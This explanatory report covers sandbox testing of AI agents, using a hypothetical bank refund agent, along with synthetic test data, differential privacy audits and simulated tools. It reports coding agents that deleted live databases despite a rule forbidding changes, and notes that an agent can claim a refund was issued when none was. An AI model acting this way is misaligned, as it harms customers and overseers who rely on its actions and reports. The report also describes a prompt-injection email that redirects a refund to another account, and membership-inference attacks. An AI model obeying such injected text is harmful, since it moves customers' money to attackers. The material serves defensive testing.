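# Testing AI systems in sandboxes with synthetic data, under attack and under drift

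## What a sandbox test is

A sandbox test tries out an AI system in an isolated, monitored environment, where it can act without affecting real people, data or services. The term comes from computer security, where a sandbox restricts what an untrusted program can access. AI developers use "sandbox" more broadly to mean a working replica of the setting where a system will work, with imitation databases and often imitation customers. They run these tests before a system enters production, where it serves real users with real data.

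Much of the interest in sandboxes is due to agents. An agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps, while a plain chatbot only answers in text. It is usually built around a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more of it. The model cannot move money or open a file by itself, so its developers give it tools, which are functions in other software. The model writes a request that names a tool and supplies the details. A surrounding program carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model uses to decide its next step.

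A hypothetical bank wants a customer service agent that reads customers' email, looks up accounts and issues refunds. A customer named Maria Lopez complains that the bank charged her a $35 fee twice. The agent calls one tool to find her account, another to list her recent transactions and a third to refund the fee, then writes back to her. If the bank has two customers of that name and the agent picks the wrong one, the refund goes to a stranger, however well the agent carries out the later steps. A minor error early in a chain of actions can grow into a serious one, which *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives as a main difference between agents and chatbots. Researchers test agents much like the bank's. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), for example, includes a simulated bank whose agent has to find the information it needs in 698 documents of policies and product terms.

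### Why teams do not test on the live system

Connecting the agent to the bank's real systems would be the simplest way to learn how it behaves, but two accidents show the risk. In April 2026, a coding agent doing routine work took nine seconds to delete the live database and then the backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the outage cut rental businesses off from their bookings for more than 30 hours, though PocketOS had its data back within days. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent being tried out by Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze on all changes. Both stories rest largely on what the founders posted on social media. In both, the agent had the access to make changes that a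 rule prohibited.

On the bank's live system, a test refund is a real payment and a test email reaches a real person. Testers also spend much of their time trying to make the agent fail, which they shouldn't do with other people's accounts.

The bank could leave the live accounts alone by copying its customer records into a separate test system, but the copy could then be breached. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, warns in *Personal Data Breaches* that major breaches frequently happen in secondary systems like this, where staff relax the safeguards or forget the system and leave it exposed to the internet. Outside contractors often have access as well. European data protection law applies equally to test and live systems. The AEPD quotes guidelines from the EU's own data protection supervisor that tell institutions to avoid real personal data in testing and to use artificial data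 where possible. If artificial data cannot make the test valid, the guidelines allow real data, but institutions must document their reasons and use as little of it as possible. The case for artificial data is stronger when the system being tested is an agent, because testers will try to trick it into revealing customer data, which would be a breach if the customers were real.

So a sandbox must keep sensitive data out and stop the system's actions from affecting anything outside it. The bank keeps sensitive data out by using synthetic data, meaning artificial records, documents or messages that stand in for real ones. It contains the system's actions by isolating the test, so that the refund tool changes a figure in a test database without paying anyone.

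### The parts of a sandbox

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) defines an AI sandbox by more than the two boundaries. It describes a controlled environment for testing AI systems at limited risk, with explicit means to isolate the system, monitor it, intervene and keep evidence. The definition has eight parts, written S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R). The paper's example is a warehouse robot, but the same parts fit the bank's agent.

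| Part | Meaning | In the bank's test |
|---|---|---|
| U, system under test | The model together with its prompts, tools, memory and other parts, as the bank would deploy it | The language model, the bank's written instructions to it, its memory of earlier emails, and its email, account and refund tools |
| E, environment | The imitation world around the system | Invented customers and accounts, a mock mail server, a mock payment system |
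| B, boundary | What separates the test from everything else | No connection to the payment network or to real mailboxes; no real passwords or customer records inside |
| C, controllable inputs | What the testers can vary | The emails that arrive, the account balances, the refund policy, delays and errors in the tools |
| M, monitors | What measures the run | A log of every tool call and every change to the database |
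| I, interventions | Ways to halt or correct a run | An automatic stop if the agent attempts a refund above $500 |
| A, records kept | The evidence that survives the run | The full log, the final database, and the versions of the model, instructions and policy |
| R, residual risk | What the test leaves uncovered | Frauds that nobody thought to include; faults that occur only in the real payment network |

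The boundary between U and E needs to be drawn carefully. If a human clerk must approve every refund above $100 in the live service, that approval step is part of the system under test. A sandbox without it tests a different and more dangerous system than the one the bank will run. It is also easier than the table suggests to have good monitors but incomplete records. Singh and colleagues describe a robot test that recorded all contact forces but cannot support a claim about safe contact because the calibration file is missing. The bank would have the same problem if it kept a perfect log of refunds but did not record which refund policy the agent was reading that day. Records and residual risk matter most when someone uses the test to support a claim about live use. Singh and colleagues hold that such a claim can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs.

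Several related terms overlap with "sandbox test". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets people compare systems, and it may or may not run inside a sandbox. A simulator imitates some part of the world, such as a payment system or a customer, and supplies the E of a sandbox without the boundary or the records. A regulator's sandbox is a legal arrangement, which *Chapter VI* of the EU AI Act describes as "a controlled framework set up by a competent authority" for developing and testing AI systems. One programme can combine the technical and legal senses of "sandbox". For example, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is giving 21 organisations computing power and synthetic datasets through its *Supercharged Sandbox* between July and December 2026, and it warns that taking part does not mean it has approved a product.

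### The conditions testers simulate

Every sandbox test starts with ordinary requests under normal conditions. Testers then use the inputs they control to introduce problems. The relevant ones here are hostile inputs, drift and unexpected interactions between components.

Hostile inputs are messages or documents written to make the system do harm. An email to the bank might look like a complaint about a fee but include a line further down telling the agent to send a $90 refund to a different account. This is prompt injection, which means placing text in material that a system reads to make it follow an attacker's instructions. It can work because the bank's instructions and the customer's email both reach the model as text, and the model may mistake one for the other. Qi and colleagues cite a real case called EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially written email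 could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. An attacker may also lie to the system. In *FraudBench* (2026), a caller tries to get a banking agent with privileged tools to take an unsafe action, and the right response may be to refuse or to transfer the caller to a human.

Drift is change after the test in the inputs, the right answers, the tools or the model itself. Say the bank tests its agent in January, when refunds of up to $100 need no human approval, and lowers the limit to $50 in April. If nobody updates the agent's instructions, it will go on issuing $80 refunds without approval, as it did when it passed the test, even though those refunds now require it.

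Unexpected interactions are failures that arise between parts that may each be working as intended. For example, the bank's payment system pays a refund but takes forty seconds to confirm it. The program around the agent waits only thirty seconds for any tool before reporting an error. The agent reads the error and sensibly tries again, so the customer gets the money twice. Testing each part alone could easily miss this. Testers look for such failures by fault injection, which means deliberately making a component fail under controlled conditions to see how the whole system responds.

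### How testers score a run

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines much of the vocabulary. A task specifies what the agent is given and what counts as success. Testers call each run of a task a trial, and the full record of that run its transcript. The outcome is the state of the environment at the end of the trial, which may differ from what the agent reports. For example, an agent can tell a customer that her refund is on its way when the database contains no refund.

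The most direct way to score a trial is therefore a state check, in which a program compares the final database with the one a correct run should produce. *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, uses this method. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) cites as an advantage that the score does not depend on a grader's subjective judgment. A state check also lets the agent reach the result by any route. A good one checks for unintended changes as well as the intended one. In the sandbox for business tasks that Li, Ko and colleagues built in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a trial fails if the agent makes the right refund but also alters an unrelated customer's record.

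State checks can reject good work that the test's writers did not foresee. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. State checks can also accept bad work, because the database does not show how the agent got there. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a banking example. Two agents file the same dispute over an unauthorised payment and leave identical databases, but only one tells the customer that the bank needs written confirmation and where to send it, as a US rule requires in that case.

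To measure how often this happens, Yu and colleagues ran seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in banking and five other regulated fields, and scored result and procedure separately. Of the 840 runs, 69% reached the right result but only 14% also followed the required procedure, so about four out of five runs with the right result failed on procedure. The grading was strict, since a single failed item, however minor, failed the whole procedure. The rules were also the benchmark's own version, so breaking them did not necessarily mean breaking the law. Even with a generous allowance for both, a bank that checked only its database would miss many procedural failures.

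The remedy is to inspect the agent's actions too. A program can read the transcript and confirm that the agent verified the customer's identity before issuing the refund, and that the amount was within the limit. Judging whether the agent explained the decision clearly, or promised something it should not have, is harder to automate with fixed rules. For this, testers commonly use a grading model, a second language model that assesses the transcript against a written list of criteria. Anthropic sketches a refund task that uses all of these checks. The database must show a processed refund and a closed ticket, the transcript must include an identity check and a refund of no more than $100, and a grading model judges whether the agent showed empathy and kept to the policy it had looked up. A grading model handles free conversation better than a fixed rule does, but it can give different verdicts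 on the same transcript, so testers need to compare its verdicts with those of human experts before relying on it. Human graders remain the standard of quality, but they are too slow and expensive to grade thousands of runs.

One trial per task is not enough, because a language model's output varies between runs on the same input. *τ-bench* introduced pass^k, the chance that all of k independent trials of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. An agent that succeeds in 75% of trials has a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). The true success rate is unknown, so testers estimate pass^k for each task by running n trials, counting the c successes, and dividing the number of ways to choose k trials from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k from all n. With 15 successes in 20 trials and k = 3, that is 455 / 1,140, or about 40%. An older measure, pass@k,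 gives the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. It suits programming, where a programmer can discard bad attempts, but not banking, where each customer gets only one attempt.

The gap between the two can be very wide. Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks but all 20 times on only 11%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest single-try success rate, averaging 66.5%, and succeeded all 20 times on 47.5% of the tasks. If it had had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would have been expected to succeed all 20 times on fewer than one in a thousand. Its failures were instead concentrated in slightly more than half of the tasks. This is useful to the bank, which could let the agent handle the kinds of request it gets right every time and send the others to staff.

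Repeated trials work only if each one starts from the same state. A refund left over from one trial would change what the agent finds in the next, so Li and colleagues restore the original database before each trial and give each trial its own set of tools.

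## Making synthetic test data and checking that it does not leak

Before the bank can test its agent, it has to fill the sandbox with synthetic customers, accounts, transactions and email. The data should be realistic enough that the agent behaves as it would at work, and it must not expose any real customer. These aims conflict when the bank makes this data from real records, because the details that make a record realistic often identify someone.

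### Four ways to fill a sandbox

The safest way to make test data uses no customer records, so none can leak. It starts from the bank's business rules and its database schema, which lists the tables and fields. A program invents a customer, opens an account for her and adds transactions that obey rules such as that every transaction belongs to an existing account and no refund exceeds the fee it repays. Libraries such as Faker supply made-up names, addresses and phone numbers. The links between tables are correct because the program creates them according to the schema. Rare cases, such as two customers named Maria Lopez, appear only if someone writes them in, and the only text comes from filled-in templates.

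For email, the bank can ask a language model to write messages and personas, which are short descriptions of invented customers with a history and a reason for writing. The prompt should include the facts of an invented account, so that a complaint about a $35 fee matches a fee in the tables. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, used a similar prompt to get material for a privacy test, asking Google's Gemma 3 model for internal emails from an American energy company around the year 2000, with interesting details and no smartphones. One of the resulting emails is about a propane delivery to Midland that will be 18 hours late because of track maintenance. They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. The example at 0.8 is fluent, but the one at 2.0 turns into fragments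 of several languages partway through, so raising the temperature is a poor way to imitate the messiness of real email.

Messages from model-written customers may also be too polished and restrained. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a guide to private synthetic data, that contractors who talk to an AI assistant for a research dataset tend to be more articulate and censor themselves more than real users do. A model playing an angry customer could easily have the same fault, and the bank can't tell without real mail to compare. The model's messages reveal nothing from the bank's files unless someone pastes them into the prompt, though they may repeat details of real people from the model's training data.

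Masking starts from real records and removes or replaces the fields that identify people. It keeps everything else, including odd transaction histories and typing errors. It also keeps the links between tables if the program replaces each account number with the same substitute everywhere. Masked records are the most realistic test data, but the remaining details can still identify people. Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi (2025), in *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic*, describe two well-known failures. In 2006 AOL published search logs that it believed to be anonymous, and journalists linked many of them to real individuals within days. A year later, researchers matched Netflix's anonymised film ratings with public data. A customer's sequence of payments may be just as distinctive. Tests built from live traffic, such as OpenAI's use of de-identified conversations and Microsoft's ProxyDrift, carry the same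 risk.

The last option is to train a generator on real rows or emails so that it produces new ones with similar patterns. It can preserve customers' writing style and relationships that nobody wrote into a rule, such as which fees provoke complaints. Rare cases are a privacy risk. If only one real customer has eleven joint accounts, a synthetic record that faithfully reproduces theirs could identify them. Ponomareva and colleagues call it "a common and dangerous misconception" that synthetic data is inherently private, since generators can memorise their training data and repeat it.

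The method the bank needs depends on what it wants to find out. In *Phantoms and Disclosures*, Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) observe that data matching only the schema of hospital records may be good enough to stress-test the software that loads them, but is of little use for studying how treatments relate to outcomes. By the same reasoning, invented accounts with model-written emails would be enough for most tests of the refund agent. A trained generator is worth the risk of leaking real data when the result depends on how real customers write and behave.

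### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change what a data-processing method outputs. It is a property of the method, so nobody can establish it by inspecting the output. Let M be a randomised method that turns a real dataset into a synthetic one, and let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets, which are identical except that one has an extra record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

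Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose that D includes Maria Lopez's record and D′ does not. If ε (epsilon) is 1 and δ (delta) is 0, any given synthetic dataset is at most e (about 2.72) times as likely to be generated from D as from D′, and vice versa. Delta is a small allowance for outcomes that break this limit. A typical choice is 1/n^1.1 for n records, which is about 3 in a million for 100,000 customers.

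The limit determines how well an attacker can guess whether someone's record was included. Suppose an attacker knows every other record in the dataset and thinks Maria's is equally likely to be in or out. Seeing the synthetic data can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. When ε is 1, odds of 1 to 1 become at most 2.72 to 1, which is a probability of 2.72/3.72, or 73%. With the same ε, an attacker who started out 1% sure that she was included could end up at most 2.7% sure. For a starting probability p, the highest probability the attacker can reach is p / (p + (1 − p)e^−ε).

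| ε | Most that the odds can grow | Highest possible accuracy from even odds (δ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88.1% |
| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.995% |

Ponomareva and colleagues describe the privacy guarantee as strong when ε is under 1 and reasonable when it is below 10. At 10, though, the formal limit on an attacker's success provides almost no protection. Real attackers do much worse than this limit because they rarely know all the other records. Anyone who chooses such a value is relying on this difference, so they should measure what an attacker can actually do.

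The guarantee also depends on the privacy unit, which is what counts as one record. In an example from Ponomareva and colleagues, a banking assistant's conversations are each treated as a record, and a generator may still learn an account number that recurs in many conversations with the same customer. The remedy is to make the customer the unit, so that neighbouring datasets differ in everything one customer contributed. Otherwise a person's protection weakens with each extra record. If the method protects single emails at ε = 1 and Maria wrote two, her ε is about 2 and the attacker's maximum success rate rises to 88%. Email raises a further problem because a message may concern both its sender and its recipient. Methods for tables usually assume that each person supplies a single row, which does not fit a customer with hundreds of transactions.

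Once the bank has made a differentially private dataset, it can copy, edit and test with it without weakening the privacy guarantee, as long as nobody consults the real records again. Each new dataset made from the same customers' records does weaken the guarantee. Five releases at ε = 1 could add up to ε = 5, although more careful accounting often gives a lower total.

Differential privacy does not hide patterns that hold across many customers. If the synthetic data shows that nearly everyone with a student account pays a certain fee, anyone who knows that Maria has a student account can infer that she pays it, even if the bank left her record out.

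### Two routes to private text

Noisy training builds the guarantee into the generator. The bank takes a language model already trained on public text and puts a label in front of each real email, such as "fee complaint". Training then repeats these steps thousands of times:

1. Draw a random batch of emails.
2. For each email separately, compute the gradient, which is the change to the model's parameters that would make that email more probable.
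3. Shrink any gradient longer than a fixed limit C down to length C, so that no single email can pull the model far.
4. Add the gradients together, and add random noise in proportion to C.
5. Divide by the batch size and move the parameters a small step in the resulting direction.

Software adds up the privacy loss from all the training steps. The bank then gives the finished model a label, and the model generates an email to match. The bank can generate as many emails as it likes because the privacy guarantee already covers the model.

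The other route, called Private Evolution, leaves the model unchanged and uses the private emails only to choose among its outputs. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) describes the loop:

1. A public model writes a set of candidate emails from a prompt that contains no private data.
2. The model writes variations on the candidates.
3. A program converts the candidates and the real emails into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Each real email votes for the candidate nearest to it.
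4. The program adds random noise to the vote counts.
5. It uses the noisy counts to select the candidates for the next round.

*Soft Voting for Policy-Aware Private Data Synthesis* (2026) represents each real record's vote as a list with a 1 for its nearest candidate and 0 for all the others. Later steps use only the sum of these lists plus noise. *InvisibleInk* (2025) proves that adding or removing one real record changes one count by at most 1. Noise considerably larger than 1 can therefore hide any one email's vote, while a candidate that resembles 500 real emails still stands out. A customer who wrote twenty emails has twenty votes, so the bank would need to cap votes per customer to protect each customer rather than just each email.

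According to Ponomareva and colleagues, noisy training produces the best text when there is enough private data and computing power. It requires access to the model's parameters and typically tens of thousands of privacy units. Voting requires only the ability to send prompts to a model, and no real email appears in a prompt. But it can select only from what the public model can write. If the bank's mail is full of product names and abbreviations that weren't in the model's training data, none of the candidates will closely resemble the real mail. Both methods also work for images, where Ponomareva and colleagues prefer voting for datasets under 5,000 records or for ε below 1. A third kind of method puts real examples in many parallel prompts and adds noise to the choice of each word, but its privacy loss grows with the length of the text.

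### What the noise costs in quality

In *When Tables Leak*, Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on synthetic rows and tested it on real ones. They scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Three generators built on the language model GPT-2 without privacy noise averaged 0.75, 0.83 and 0.92. A fourth, built on GPT-2 with differential privacy at ε = 10, averaged 0.50, which is no better than chance, so its data was useless for prediction. The result comes from one differentially private method with default settings on a handful of benchmark tables. Training with noise is known to need careful tuning, so a better-tuned generator could lose much less predictive value.

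Mitchell and colleagues measured the extra computing needed for text by training a small Gemma model on emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, with each email's gradient limited as described above. Without noise, the model took about 1,200 steps to predict unseen emails as well as an ordinarily trained one. It took 2,700 steps when they added noise equal to only 0.4% of the gradient limit, which is far too little for a meaningful privacy guarantee.

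A strict privacy guarantee makes rare cases the hardest to reproduce, and better engineering cannot entirely prevent this. By definition, a pattern that only one customer shows must be almost as likely to appear in the synthetic data when that customer is missing from the real data. If three customers in 100,000 fell for a particular fraud, a generator with such a guarantee will probably lose it. Testers who want that fraud in the sandbox should add it by hand.

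### Measuring leaks with a control group

The usual way to audit a generator is membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a given record was in the generator's training data. The auditor takes a mix of real records that were in the training data (members) and real records that were not, and scores each by how strongly the synthetic data suggests that it was a member. The audit measures how well the scores separate the two groups. AUC is again one measure, here the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Another common measure is the share of members identified at a fixed false-alarm rate, which shows whether an attacker can be confident about a few people even when guessing badly about most.

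Amin and colleagues show why held-out records are essential. They randomly split each dataset in half and gave the generator only one half. They then searched the synthetic text for personal details, such as phone numbers, that belonged to exactly one person in the source. A match with the held-out half must be a coincidence, unless the underlying model had already seen the data. They call these matches phantom disclosures.

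| How they made the text | Source | Matches with the training half | Matches with the held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each record, under orders to omit personal details | Postings | 116 | 5 |
| Gemma 3 1B, fine-tuned without noise | Finance | 492 | 271 |
| Gemma 3 1B, fine-tuned with noise, ε = 10 | Finance | 15 | 11 |

The model fine-tuned without noise produced 763 matches. The 271 from the half not used for training were certainly coincidences, and the 492 from the training half probably include about as many coincidences. The excess of roughly 220 is a better estimate of what the model leaked. With noise, the difference between the halves was no greater than chance would produce. That is encouraging, but 26 matches are too few to detect a small leak.

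Gemini's rewriting left few personal details in most datasets but failed badly on this dataset. Removing such details, as masking does, was often not enough to prevent leaks. By comparing the meaning of real and synthetic New York Times comments, Amin and colleagues could separate real comments that had been used to make the synthetic data from those that had not, with an AUC of 0.93. Each synthetic comment paraphrased a particular real one, and an unusual opinion remains recognisable in new words.

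### Planting records in text

Auditors can also put fake, recognisable records into the source data and look for traces of them in the output. When they audit a model directly, the planted record can be a string of random words. They measure the probability the model assigns to that string and compare it with the probabilities of similar strings they left out of the source data.

Planting a random string in the training data is a poor leak test for synthetic text, because the attacker sees only the emails that the model writes, and the model may memorise the string without ever including it in one. The planted record has to be unusual enough to leave a trace, but ordinary enough that the model will write something like it. An earlier design by Meeus and colleagues joined the opening of a real record to a moderately surprising ending written by a model. Mitchell and colleagues instead had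 a model write the whole record at a high temperature, which requires no private data and lets staff read the planted records freely.

They also changed how they looked for traces, because a planted email might slightly alter the wording or topics of thousands of synthetic emails without appearing in any of them. They trained a second model on the synthetic emails and checked whether it gave the planted emails a higher probability than it gave similar emails they had held back. To try this, they fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on about 466,000 Enron emails, replacing some with 3,000 planted ones that appeared ten times each, and generated 100,000 synthetic emails without differential privacy. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this test detected 33% of the planted emails written at temperature 2.0, while an older method that counts pairs of neighbouring words detected 1.5%. For planted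 strings of random words, the new test detected only 2.4%.

A clean audit is therefore only as reliable as the attack it uses, since the older method would have passed a dataset that the newer one showed to be leaking. Repetition also mattered greatly. When each planted email appeared three times instead of ten, the second model caught between 1.8% and 2.8%, depending on the type. The large figure is weak evidence about an email that occurs once, but it is a reason to worry about an account number that recurs in ten emails from the same customer.

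### Memorised digits in tables

Language models can also generate tables, writing each row as text, a few characters at a time. Ward and colleagues suspected that such models memorise strings of digits. Their attack turns every row into a string and measures the edit distance between real and synthetic rows, meaning the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. A real row very close to a synthetic row was probably in the source data.

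In the first experiment, each model received 32, 64 or 128 real rows in a prompt and was asked for more like them. Across 35 public datasets, this made 315 runs per model. The attack's average AUC was 0.63 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.58 for TabPFN-v2, a model designed for tables, and 0.54 for GPT-4o-mini. In each model's 20 worst runs, the averages were 0.97, 0.97 and 0.60. The 0.97 averages cover only runs selected for their high scores, and the models are about two years old. They still matter to a bank that will release one dataset, because it cannot know beforehand whether its run will be among the worst. Models leaked more when the prompt had fewer rows, and a developer who needs test data quickly is likely to paste in only a few dozen.

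Fine-tuned language models generally leaked less, with average AUCs from 0.53 to 0.65. The leak grew with the amount of synthetic data, and making ten times as many rows as the original table, instead of the same number, raised the AUC by up to 0.20. Two older kinds of generator, which produce a whole row at once and never handle digits as text, stayed close to 0.50. So did the differentially private generator, but its data had no predictive value.

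### Does leakage survive differential privacy?

Mustaquim and colleagues say that synthetic data does leak. They generated synthetic tables with six methods, two of them differentially private, and grouped similar synthetic rows into clusters. They then measured the distance from each cluster's most central row to the nearest real row, and treated a short distance as a sign of leakage.

This measurement cannot support the claim. Mustaquim and colleagues trained every generator on the whole dataset, so they had no non-members for comparison. If thousands of customers have similar accounts, a good generator will produce a cluster of similar records, and the cluster's centre will be close to some real customer's record. It would probably be just as close to the record of a customer whom the bank had left out of the training data. That is inference about a population, which differential privacy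 permits. They also do not state the ε they used, and their figures conflict. In their summary, fewer than 10% of the central rows from PrivBayes, one of the private methods, are within a distance of 0.1 from real census records, but in their table at least 90% are within 0.052.

Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*. They tested whether an attacker could tell from the synthetic text if a real record had been inserted once or left out. They used four datasets, three kinds of generator and five values of ε, and concentrated on records that were unusual or had rare labels. Without differential privacy, the best attacks on these records reached AUCs of 0.79 to 0.83. With it, the AUC fell to between 0.55 and 0.65 but stayed above chance at every ε. The attacks identified up to 18% of the inserted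 records at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

This leak does concern individuals, because the two cases differ in whether the person was included, and the guarantee allows it. If S in the definition is the set of outputs that lead the attacker to answer "yes, she was included", then the rate of correct alarms can be at most e^ε times the rate of false ones, plus δ. A ratio of 18 to 5 is 3.6, which any ε above about 1.3 allows. The guarantee limits leakage but does not rule it out, and Sun and colleagues measured part of the leakage it allows.

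They also found that about a tenth of the records accounted for roughly 40% of the remainder, and that nothing about a record predicted whether it would be in that tenth. The exposed records changed from one release to the next. A bank therefore has to audit each new dataset, because removing its most unusual customers' records in advance would not protect it.

A test by Mitchell and colleagues shows that "trained with differential privacy" means little without a number for the strength of the guarantee. With the tiny amount of noise mentioned earlier, an attacker with access to the model could still detect emails planted only once. Here too, the attack did not break the formal guarantee, which was so weak at that setting that it allowed practically perfect detection.

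### Why a search for copies is not a privacy test

Checking that no synthetic row equals a real row misses copies with small changes. If a generator reproduces Maria's account number and balance but alters her age by a year, the check passes. Requiring a minimum distance between synthetic and real rows does not solve this, because two rows can be far apart numerically and still share long runs of digits. RealTabFormer, whose training enforces distance from the real rows, leaked the most of all the fine-tuned generators that Ward and colleagues tested. Synthetic text can also leak without exact copies, as happened with the paraphrased newspaper comments and the planted emails.

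The check also raises false alarms. In a table that records only age band, region and account type, thousands of customers share each combination, so a generator that never saw any of their records would still produce matches. Amin and colleagues found 271 matches with people whose records the generator had never received. Distinguishing such coincidences from leaks requires a comparison with held-out records.

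Deleting every synthetic record that matches a real one can itself create a leak. Suppose a bank's synthetic data includes many customers aged 61, 62, 64 and 65 from a small town, but none aged 63. An attacker who knows that the bank deletes matches can conclude that it has a real 63-year-old customer there. This filtering also uses the real records after the bank has added the noise, so the differential privacy guarantee no longer covers the released data.

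## Simulating the tools and the users

Besides synthetic records, the bank's agent needs tools that respond to its calls and customers who answer its questions. Testers simulate both with software, so the value of the test depends on fidelity, meaning how closely each simulated part behaves like the real one.

### Four ways to replace a tool

The simplest way to simulate a tool is to replay recorded replies. Testers call the real service, store what it returns and play it back whenever the agent makes the same call. The data is genuine, and every run gets the same answer, even from a tool such as a share-price lookup whose real answer changes all day. But agents often word a call in a way that nobody recorded. *Firefly* (2026), a method for generating tool-use data from real services, first uses a program to search the recordings for the same call. If there is none, a language model examines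 the most similar ones and returns a stored reply unchanged if it judges that the two calls mean the same, as when they differ only in a plural. If nothing matches, the agent gets an error. Of all the replies that reached the agent, 78.9% were exact copies of real output.

Recordings would work for the bank's fee policy, which stays the same throughout a conversation, but not for refunds, because Maria Lopez's list of transactions should change once the agent has refunded her. *MIRAGE* (2026) compared ways to imitate microservices, the small programs that make up a large online service. Recordings and other methods that fix their answers in advance got some of the structure of a reply right but rarely reproduced its values. On average, they fully passed at most 7% of scenarios.

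A stateful mock is a program with its own database. When the agent asks for a refund, the program checks the request against its rules, changes the database and reports what happened. Later calls read the changed database. The simulated shop in *τ-bench* works this way, with 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 15 tools written as Python functions, seven of which can change data. A mock can also fail on command, which is useful for fault injection. Its weakness is that its programmers may leave out some of the real service's behaviour. *MultiVerse* (2026) imitates online services by coding the behaviour that their documentation describes, and it lists its omissions. Its version of Google Docs supports 5 of the 40 types of request in one of the main editing functions, and some of its other services lack logins or usage quotas. Testing an agent on a service without quotas would not reveal that it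 would exhaust them in live use.

A language model can also simulate a tool. Given a description of the tool and the agent's call, it writes a plausible reply. This approach goes back to ToolEmu, a 2023 system that emulated tools this way to expose the safety risks when agents misuse them. Testers don't have to program each tool, so they can try an agent with dozens of tools in an afternoon, including some that do not exist yet.

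The last option is to run the real software in isolation. The bank could install a second copy of its refund system with an empty database and no connection to the payment network. That copy would apply the real rules, including those that nobody documented. Preparing it takes more work, because testers have to create matching accounts, permissions and linked records in every connected system and restore them all before each run. Outside services also change over time, so scores from different months are not comparable. *MultiVerse* gives this as a reason for simulating those services. The bank also can't install a copy of another company's card network, so it will have to simulate at least that part.

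### One refund, two simulated tools

Suppose Maria's account holds $412.10 and shows two $35 fees, numbered 101 and 102. The agent refunds one, does some other work, and then checks that the refund arrived.

| The agent's call | Stateful mock | What a language model might write |
|---|---|---|
| List transactions | Fees 101 and 102; balance $412.10 | Fees 101 and 102; balance $412.10 |
| Refund fee 102 | Finds the fee, sees no earlier refund, adds $35 and reports success | Refund successful; new balance $447.10 |
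| Look up the fee policy | The policy | The policy |
| List transactions again | Fees 101 and 102 and a $35 refund; balance $447.10 | Fees 101 and 102; balance $412.10 |
| Refund fee 102 again | Error: fee 102 already refunded | Refund successful; new balance $447.10 |

The mock gets the second list right because it reads the list from the database. The language model has no database and must work out what the account now contains from, at best, the text of the earlier calls. If it overlooks the refund, it will write a typical list for a customer who complains about two fees, with both fees and no refund. The agent, which was careful to check its work, reasonably concludes that the refund failed and issues another. The log then shows a double refund that the real system would have refused, and the testers may blame the agent for it.

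Simulation errors can also favour the agent. If the agent enters an account number that does not exist, a mock returns an error, but a language model simulating the tool may well report success.

Keeping a record of earlier calls helps a model simulate tools. *Gecko* (2026) maintains a short summary of what those calls have changed and gives it to the model with each new call. To test whether the simulated replies were good enough, a grading model judged whether agents had completed their tasks in runs with real tools and in runs with simulated ones. It recognised 96.7% of the successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated tools, and it caught 87.5% of the failures in both cases. That may be enough for Gecko's purpose, which is to let an agent rehearse its calls before making them, but it is not enough for a bank that wants to know whether one refund in a hundred goes wrong.

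### How well models keep track of changes

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured this ability directly in *EnvSimBench*. They took 400 tool calls from 167 small programmed environments, such as a system for managing investment funds, and recorded the true result of each call. They gave a language model the full contents of the database before the call, the call and the tool's code. The model had to write the tool's reply and list every change the call would make to the database. The reply counted as correct only if it matched the real one exactly, and the list only if applying its changes produced exactly the right database.

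All seven models got the database right at least 97% of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. They were right in 36% to 72% of cases with a single change, and in no more than 4% with five. A refund could easily make five changes, by adding a payment, raising the balance, marking the fee as refunded, updating the customer's refund total for the year and writing a line in the audit log.

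The replies often gave no sign of the error. When a call with three or more changes left the database wrong, four of the models still wrote exactly the right reply 50% to 64% of the time. In the bank's test, the agent would receive a perfect confirmation of a refund that had changed the wrong figures or none at all, and nobody reading the conversation would notice until a later call exposed the error.

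The scoring was strict, since one wrong field made the whole database wrong, and some fields were clock times, which a model cannot predict. The main results also come from models that answered without reasoning at length first, and newer models may do better. But the task was easier than simulating a tool through a whole conversation, because the model was given the correct database for every call and its mistakes never carried over. Liu and colleagues also trained a small model for the task. It got 45% of all the databases right, compared with 42% for the best general model, but it too was near zero when a call made five or more changes.

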